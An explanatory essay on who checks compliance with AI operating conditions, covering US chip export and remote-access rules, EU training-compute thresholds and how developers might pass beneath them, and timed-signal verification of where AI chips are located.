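# Who Checks Compliance When AI Rules Are Enforced Through Chips, Cloud Access and Deployment

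## What an operating condition is and what it takes to check one

An operating condition is a requirement that a company must meet before it may train an AI system, run it or offer it to users. Governments have begun to write such conditions into export licences and rules for data centres, and researchers have proposed many more. Each condition depends on a lever, which is something that a government or a supplier can withhold: advanced chips, rented computing power ("compute"), or permission to release a model. A condition also needs a checker, meaning the company, agency, person or device whose job is to find out whether anyone is breaking it. Checkers tend to get less attention than levers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that policy proposals rely on on-chip meters and remote off-switches without asking whether anybody can build them, what they would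 cost, or what sort of opponent they would have to withstand.

The first of three examples is an export licence that limits who may use a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to presume that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews these sales case by case, provided that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must also submit a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before shipment, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal tests a sample from each batch. The laboratory is the most independent checker in the arrangement, but it measures only how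 powerful the chips are. To check who uses them, BIS relies on the buyer's own screening, though it reserves the right to verify what applicants certify by any method it chooses.

The second example caps how much computing power a customer may rent. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls from chip sales to remote access, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP, the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules). The limit applies to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, and to companies owned by a parent there. Around 570 of the most powerful chips covered by the January rule would reach that figure.

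The third example is a hypothetical law that lets a company serve a model to the public only after an outside body has tested it. Permission to deploy is the lever, and the testing body is the checker. Britain has a similar arrangement, but Ansari notes that its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under a statutory mandate. Even if testing were compulsory, the tester would have to trust that users later get the same model it examined.

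### The chain from chip to user

Many parties handle a chip before anyone uses a model that runs on it, starting with the chip's designer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data centre graphics chips. A designer knows precisely what its chip can do and roughly how many exist. The January rule draws on this kind of record by requiring applicants to report the chip's speed, memory bandwidth and peak power, the number already shipped to American customers, and the reason for any change in specification.

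A chip factory knows whose design it is making and in what quantity, but it learns what the finished chip is for and who will end up with it largely from the designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been trying to make factories rely less on the designer's word. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and for the firms that assemble and test chips. The November 2026 rule then narrowed the cases in which these companies' statements about a finished chip suffice when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern.

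Exporters hold invoices that show the buyer, destination, product, quantity and date. For some sales to American-owned facilities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, they must send these details to BIS every month, along with the names of the parties' ultimate parents. Exporters used to know little about what happened after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Under the November rule, exporters are therefore expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers.

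The data centre operator runs the chips, for itself or for tenants. For billing, it records which chips each customer used and for how many hours, how the network linked them, and how much power they drew. Ansari rates these records as the most immediately available source of information in the field. They show that a big job is running and who is paying, but not directly what the job is. They also cover only one operator's machines, so a customer who rents from three companies looks like three smaller customers.

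The developer knows what it trained, on what data, with how much compute and how the model performed in tests. It is also very often the party under suspicion. The deployer, the company that runs the finished model for users, can log requests and answers and knows which version it is serving, but only the user knows what the answers are for. Developers and deployers are often different companies, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats them as separate potential adversaries. A dishonest deployer can lie about which model it is running. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the parameters that anyone can then download and run), the deployer may be someone the developer doesn't know, who runs the model on a rented server and keeps no logs.

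Companies at the top of the supply chain know the most about the hardware but little about how it will be used. An exporter can count every chip it ships without knowing whether the chips will be used to forecast weather or write malware. Harmful use becomes known at the bottom of the chain, where the person writing the malware has no reason to report it.

### Watching, proving and stopping

Ansari's April 2026 paper sorts the available tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means detecting what people are using compute for. Verification means establishing that a claim of compliance is true. Enforcement means constraining the rule-breaker or imposing a penalty. Under a rental cap, the operator monitors use through its billing records, an inspector verifies the customer's claim to have stayed under the cap, and suspending the account enforces the cap.

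Rule writers can easily include the first and last of these and assume they have included the middle one too. The EU attaches duties to models trained above a set amount of compute, and the United States did so until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and none had an independent technical means of confirming them or finding an unreported training run. The same paper finds a similar gap in export controls, which assume that someone can confirm a chip's end use after sale, detect its diversion through a third country and keep barred customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provided no means of doing any of these. The November rule tries to prevent such rentals, but it relies on paperwork and questions.

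Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, and those ready for use today are mostly for monitoring or enforcement. The only verification mechanism rated "currently deployable" without qualification is the oldest, in-person inspection. The exact ratings are uncertain because they are one author's judgments, based on other people's papers. The overall pattern is harder to doubt, since billing systems and account suspensions already exist for commercial reasons, while proofs of compliance do not.

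A check on the chips an auditor knows about, however thorough, cannot show what is running on chips the auditor doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, requires a cluster's operator to prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared jobs there, but leaves undeclared clusters out of scope.

### Why compute attracts rule-makers

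A checker can learn little about harm from compute. The standard case for starting there, made by Sastry and colleagues, is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that the other ingredients of AI are not.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas a published algorithm or dataset costs almost nothing to copy and cannot be recalled. Chips are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed, while no comparable unit exists for a research team's talent. Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies make the chips. The Dutch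 firm ASML builds the lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A rule that binds a few companies at the top of the supply chain therefore reaches nearly everyone further down it.

The same paper acknowledges several limits. Someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one does not reveal which models it hosts, and most data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that checkers must watch more machines as dangerous work needs less compute.

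Another difficulty is that capability no longer comes from training alone. Ansari's September 2026 paper points out that a model can do more if it runs longer or many times on the same question, and that existing compute thresholds ignore this. A regulator could also count deployment compute, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that this requires learning something about what the compute was for, which intrudes more on customers than asking whether a large training run is under way. Much of the appeal of regulating through compute is that the checker needs to know little, and that advantage shrinks once a rule depends on the compute's purpose.

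### The case for regulating use

Others would leave chips and training alone and regulate what people do with AI. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes someone who hurts a person with one, and lawmakers see no need for separate rules on how hammers are made. a16z is a venture capital firm with money in AI companies, so it has a stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), reaches a similar view from the developer's side. He argues that the creator of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so regulation should fall on the applications that could do the most damage, for instance in hospitals, courts or power grids.

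Sastry and colleagues accept that deployment rules belong in any regime but argue that they are not enough on their own. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a checker will miss many copies, including stolen ones. Some harms also don't depend on the scale of deployment. A single user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can pass it on to anyone, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it before any public release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that many supposedly use-based rules impose duties before any harm has occurred, and that targeting the developer will often be the more efficient way to deal with misuse.

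The hammer argument works well for harms such as fraud, where a victim complains and a court can reach the culprit. It works badly where the first breach could be catastrophic, because punishment would come too late. In those cases, somebody has to check earlier in the chain, where the information is poorer.

### Four questions for any checker

Whatever the lever, the same questions help to judge whether a check would hold:

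1. What can the checker see?
2. What must it take on trust?
3. What does it lose by reporting a breach?
4. What can it do about one?

Banks are a good test case because most countries require them to identify their customers and report suspicious dealings. A bank sees identity documents and every payment that crosses its own accounts, but not accounts at other banks. It accepts without checking much of what customers say about where their money came from, and a chain of shell companies can hide the real owner. A bank may lose a customer by reporting them, so the state counters that incentive by fining banks that fail to look. A bank can refuse an account, delay a payment or close the relationship itself, and it can pass its suspicions to an authority with powers to investigate.

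Ansari describes how a developer could divide one training run among several cloud providers so that each piece stays below the reporting threshold. People hide large sums of money in a similar way, by splitting them into small amounts across several banks. Each bank sees little wrong, and the pattern shows only when someone compares the banks' records.

Advocates of customer checks for cloud companies cite banks as their model. The comparison is fair for checking who a customer is, but weaker for checking what the customer is using the service for. A payment record shows the payer, the payee and the sum, which is most of what a money-laundering investigator wants to know. A record of chip-hours shows the customer and the quantity, but not what the chips computed. A cloud company may also do worse than a bank on the third question, because a single tenant who rents thousands of chips can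 provide a large part of its income.

The November 2026 rule is meant to change the answer to that third question for chip suppliers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre will not or cannot say enough about its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign. On either reading, a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking, but it still has to take the data centre's answer largely on trust.

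## Writing a condition in units that can be measured

BIS wrote its rental limit in TPP, so a supplier and an official can each calculate whether an order exceeds it and should get the same answer. With a condition on "powerful" models or "large" clusters, both would have to guess what those words cover. Drafters have mostly chosen among five units: the number of chips, their TPP, the operations used to train a model (training FLOP), the developer's revenue, and the model's test results.

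Chips are the easiest to count, but a count doesn't distinguish old chips from new ones, so US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and BIS's limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Chip counts and TPP are both easy to verify, but neither measures what the owner does with the chips.

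Training FLOP comes closer to what worries regulators, because it measures work done with the chips. But only the developer has the complete record of that work.

### Who adds up the operations

The EU sets two thresholds in training FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, images or video probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Facts about a particular model can overturn either presumption. For example, a model that only transcribes speech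 falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set a higher threshold in the United States. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

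In the EU, providers estimate their own compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must send its estimate and method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It must also keep records of how it arrived at the figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

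The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines give a large company a reason to report honestly, but the AI Office still starts from the company's own number, and Ansari criticises this reliance on self-reported figures.

A provider can make its estimate in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, or multiply the number of model parameters by the amount of training data and the operations that each step takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a checker compare the two results. This comparison is weak evidence if the developer supplies all the inputs, because a careful developer could falsify them so that the results agree. It is stronger if the data centre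 operator supplies the chip-hours, which Heim and Koessler point out it can do without seeing the model's design or training data.

### From chips to operations

The hardware method also lets a drafter translate a limit on operations into chips and days:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. It would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations, and about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

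The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications, but the 40 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26-operation run at about $70 million, at $1.80 an hour for each H100, which implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each chip. The example above assumes 4 × 10^14. At the higher speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 160 days. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company has and how long they ran could therefore misjudge the total by a factor of nearly two. To narrow the range, the inspector needs the developer's logs or the operator's measurements.

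Legal wording can introduce further errors. The AI Act counts "floating point operations", whereas the American order counted "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler prefer plain "operations", so that a model stays covered if its developer switches to another kind of arithmetic.

### What belongs in the total

Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on a huge amount of data, then shape it for use through fine-tuning and other post-training. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used in both stages, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total and added 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting for each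 version would be a heavy burden for little extra accuracy.

A year later, the Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-wrote, recommended counting by default everything that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The change makes sense because by then developers were putting more of their effort into the later stages.

The disagreement matters because a company near the threshold will choose whichever method gives the lower number. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that such ambiguities create loopholes. It also calls for accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. If computation used to make a model safer counts towards the threshold, a developer close to it has a reason to do less safety work.

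Another problem is deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Changes by the original developer never create a new model. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the original compute, so most companies that modify a model will stay far below a third, even if they change its behaviour a great deal.

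### How capability passes under the line

A threshold on training compute is based on the assumption that a model trained with less compute can do less. Developers can weaken this link between compute and capability in at least three ways, often for ordinary commercial reasons.

The most direct way to reach a capability with less training computation is to spend more computation each time somebody uses the model. Ansari suggests in his September paper that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. His figures are illustrative, but they would put the second model at a tenth of the EU's threshold.

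Post-training can also improve a model's capabilities by far more than the compute it uses would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ansari's April paper describes a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never deploys it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. A duty that begins when training begins would cover the larger model, but one that begins at release might cover neither. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so drafters who want to cover the larger model need to include it explicitly.

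A checker who sees only the compute figure will miss all of these. The first sign may be a model that performs much better in tests than others with a similar declared total. Better data or a better algorithm could explain that result just as well, so it justifies little more than questions to the developer.

### How a threshold ages

A fixed compute limit becomes less protective as methods improve, even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a regulator sets the limit at 10^25 to leave a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the margin lasts log 10 / log *r* years. That is about 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *r* is 6.

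Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A tenfold margin would then last between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A sixfold yearly fall lies just outside the range, but the range describes an older generation of models.

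Few legislatures work that fast. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without new legislation, but Ansari notes that the Act includes no formula for doing so. An amendment that took two years could use up the whole margin. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regularly convening a panel of experts to revise the limits, and giving regulators the power to act quickly on the panel's advice.

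Larger training runs and cheaper computing power have the opposite effect on thresholds. A threshold that once covered only a few leading companies will cover more and more ordinary ones. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in around 1.7 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips.

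Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. Regulators must lower it as methods improve if they want to keep catching models with a particular dangerous capability, but raise it if they want to keep catching only the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Such a threshold would eventually exclude a model that can do everything today's most worrying models can, if enough other models had overtaken it.

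### First filter or final decision

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the compute thresholds governments have written are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She finds no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Some harms that grow with model size, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised data, appear in models far below either threshold. One example she gives of how size can mislead people is Aya 23 8B, a language model that easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters.

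That example is weaker evidence against FLOP limits than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use more operations than its size suggests. It does show how much better data and methods can make up for size. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, and an index that combines several measures. A moving percentile would keep up with the field, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would exceed the threshold, since that would depend on what its competitors released.

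Heim and Koessler concede a good deal of this. Compute predicts how well a model does on its training task, which predicts its capability, which predicts its risk, but each of these links is loose. They defend compute only as a first filter. It is cheap to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safety measures the company must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a duty merely to register a model does little harm if the threshold is wrong, and that until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

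Using the compute threshold as a filter addresses the worry about harmless models above it, which lose some time to paperwork and tests. It does less about dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't trigger tests for them. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements in post-training, but general progress in algorithms could use up that margin within a few years. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. The Joint Research Centre study found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened by 2025, but concluded that training compute was still the best measure available before release.

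### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Some proposed treaties use compute thresholds to decide what nobody may do, a use that Heim and Koessler would reject. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four proposals published in 2025: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

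| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Other prohibitions | Monitored or licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP and of hardware above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Hardware above 10^19 operations a second | Licences for training above 10^25 FLOP, for hardware above 10^17 operations a second, and for modifications that increase capability |
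| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Hardware above 10^20 operations a second | Licences for training above 10^25 FLOP and for hardware above 10^18 operations a second |

The threshold for the strictest prohibition is a thousand times lower than the threshold for the loosest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not rely on capability tests for the main limit because a test cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. They accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk.

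An inspector can check limits on hardware speed by counting chips, without the developer's logs. These limits also restrict how quickly anyone can reach the training limit. On the same H100 assumptions as before, Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 operations a second is the peak speed of 10,000 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach the prohibited 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit allows 100,000 chips, which would reach it in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues' 16 chips would pass their monitoring threshold in 18 days but take about five years to reach their prohibition threshold.

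These times apply only to one group of chips working alone, and a developer that linked several groups would need less time. Enforcing the lowest limits also requires finding very small facilities, which is much harder than finding large ones.

### Counting revenue or testing capability

A revenue threshold relies on checks that already exist. Accountants add up a company's income, auditors test the accounts, and tax authorities can punish false figures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combined revenue with compute, placing its heaviest duties on developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

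Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what its models can do. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024, and a start-up can spend that much of its investors' money before selling anything. A large company could also place its development work in a subsidiary with little income. If the rule counts the whole group's revenue, the arrangement should be visible in the group's accounts.

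Tested capability is closer to the harm than any of the other units, but it is much harder to check. An official can check a FLOP estimate with a calculator, whereas a capability test requires specialists and access to the model. Hooker notes that governments have a severe shortage of these specialists. The test also comes late, because nobody can run it until the model exists.

Capability results are also easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, while deliberately cutting training compute usually does reduce capability. Even an honest test can understate what a model can do if the tester does not try hard enough, so Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune the model and apply other improvements to bring out its full capabilities. Two competent testers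 with different budgets could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, so a condition based on tested capability has to specify the tester's access, tools and effort as well as the score that counts as a breach.

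## Conditions on selling chips and on where they are kept

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the country, so a limit on chips is much easier to test than a limit on what a model can do. Checking becomes harder once the chip reaches its buyer. The US rule of 15 January 2026 on selling chips to China requires nine certifications from the exporter, five of which concern what happens after delivery.

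### The January 2026 rule, step by step

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits how fast it can run a large model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chips must be shipped to China from the United States. TSMC makes most such chips in Taiwan, so many will have to cross the Pacific twice, but every shipment will be on American soil before it goes to China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse sales to a Chinese company's data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia.

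Exporters must first certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips meant for those customers. An American company whose order is late will notice and has good reason to complain to BIS.

The rule also caps sales of each chip to China and Macau at half the amount American customers have received for use in the United States. If they have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 may go to China and Macau. BIS's introduction to the rule compares shipments of the product, while the binding text compares total TPP. The limits are the same for a single unchanged chip. But if a company sold China a version with half the TPP, and BIS accepted it as the same product, the binding text would allow twice as many chips as the introduction. Officials can check either limit against shipping records, but if several companies export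 the same chip, only BIS can add up their sales.

The next five certifications deal with the buyer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use. It passes on the buyer's account of how it screens its customers, lists the intended remote users in certain countries, and describes the site's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify two promises. The buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees, and it will not give barred parties remote access to anything trained on the chips. The exporter may verify these promises by asking the buyer, since the rule allows verification "through the ultimate consignee".

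For the ninth certification, an independent American laboratory tests a sample it picks itself to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. This gives the laboratory a reason to be honest even though the exporter is its customer.

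| Condition | What BIS receives | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is below the performance limits | Laboratory certificate | A test of sample chips |
| American orders and factory capacity do not suffer | Exporter's supply data | Business records, and complaints from late customers |
| China sales stay within half of American sales | Exporter's shipment figures | Business records |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter's confirmation | The exporter's word, and the buyer's behind it |
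| Buyer screens remote users | Description of procedures and a list of users | The buyer's word |
| Model weights stay with named users | Exporter's verification | The buyer's word |
| Site is secure | Exporter's description | The exporter's word, unless somebody visits |

BIS has committed to confirming the relevant certifications routinely. It expects the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That gives an exporter time to pass on a customer's answers but hardly enough to investigate them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), such investigation is very difficult inside China in any case, because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and the state deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military industry.

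*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers under the new policy by 11 May 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list is separate from BIS's definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule. But they suggest that two parts of the government can disagree about whether a buyer is military, even before anyone has to trace a chip. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 sales to China, so there is little evidence yet of whether buyers keep these promises.

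### Timing a chip's reply

Several proposals would replace part of this trust with a measurement of where the chip is. GPS is a poor choice because its signals cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The favoured method uses a server at a known place, called a landmark, which sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

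maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has declared a chip to be in Singapore. If the chip answers a landmark there in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A careful checker would allow for radio and satellite links, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

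A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect a busy network or an indirect cable route. The checker can reduce this problem by sending many messages and keeping the fastest time, and can narrow the area with landmarks in other directions. Checking location is harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to get a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China, and ordinary network delays could easily push the reply past that limit.

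The method works because a smuggler can add delay but cannot make light travel faster. It fails if something other than the chip can answer. Abdou (2018), in *Internet Location Verification*, showed that people could fool the leading delay-based methods of locating internet users by making the delays look longer or shorter. Modern AI chips allow a defence that those methods lacked, because each chip holds a secret key that it can use to sign messages. The landmark can send a fresh random number and accept only a reply signed by the right chip. A proxy server near the landmark cannot produce that signature, and forwarding the message to the real chip adds delay.

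The location check then depends on the key staying in the chip. If somebody copied the key, a device near the landmark could answer while the chip worked in another country. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract a key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. Nobody knows yet whether it would work as well on hundreds of thousands of chips that age and change temperature. In the meantime, a checker could catch a copied key if the same identity answered from two places, or if an inspector visited the declared site and found no working chip there.

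A smuggled chip is more likely to simply stop responding. Chips also break, and some operators keep sensitive clusters off the internet, so a missing reply doesn't by itself prove that a chip was smuggled. Whoever drafts such a condition has to specify how often a chip must respond, how many missed replies count as a warning, and who then goes to check.

The cost is small next to the value of the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers thought that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had already judged timed signals the most promising of the methods it compared. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise,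 Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly found that timed signals and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that signals were better value for money. They would use signals for all the chips and add a small number of inspections. Combining the two makes sense because inspectors cannot be everywhere and landmark servers cannot detect whether somebody has opened a chip.

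Knowing a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats the location of a chip, the identity of its user and the purpose of the work as three separate things to verify. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a server in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Timing a signal to the server would give the same result in both cases. Hoefer is right about this, and it is why BIS added a separate rule on remote access in November 2026. His argument that smugglers can route the signals through proxies is less convincing. That works against a method that relies on internet addresses, but a detour makes a timed reply slower, and the proxy cannot produce the chip's signature.

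### What the Chip Security Act would accept

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The US House of Representatives' July draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require location verification for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft names three acceptable methods and lets the department approve others that establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

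Companies could rely on periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. An auditor who only counts boxes is easy to deceive. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers who pass inspections by showing replica servers that do not work, while the real ones run elsewhere. The auditor can catch this by switching on a random sample and having each chip sign a message. A company that knows the date of the audit can also bring chips back for the day, so surprise visits work better than scheduled ones.

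A company headquartered in the United States could instead certify periodically that it can account for all its chips. The department would have to be satisfied that the company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control of them. This would suit a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centers abroad. Such a provider has a lot to lose from a false certificate, but the check still relies on what the company reports about itself.

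The third method is timed signals from a trusted landmark. The draft would not let the department use the Act to require a new hardware feature for this, so the method would have to rely on the existing key and a software update. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that a software check is easier to fool than one built into tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the check would still deter large smuggling projects, because the smugglers would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Faking one chip's location may be worth the trouble to somebody with a good laboratory, but faking ten thousand would give a smuggler far more chances to make a mistake.

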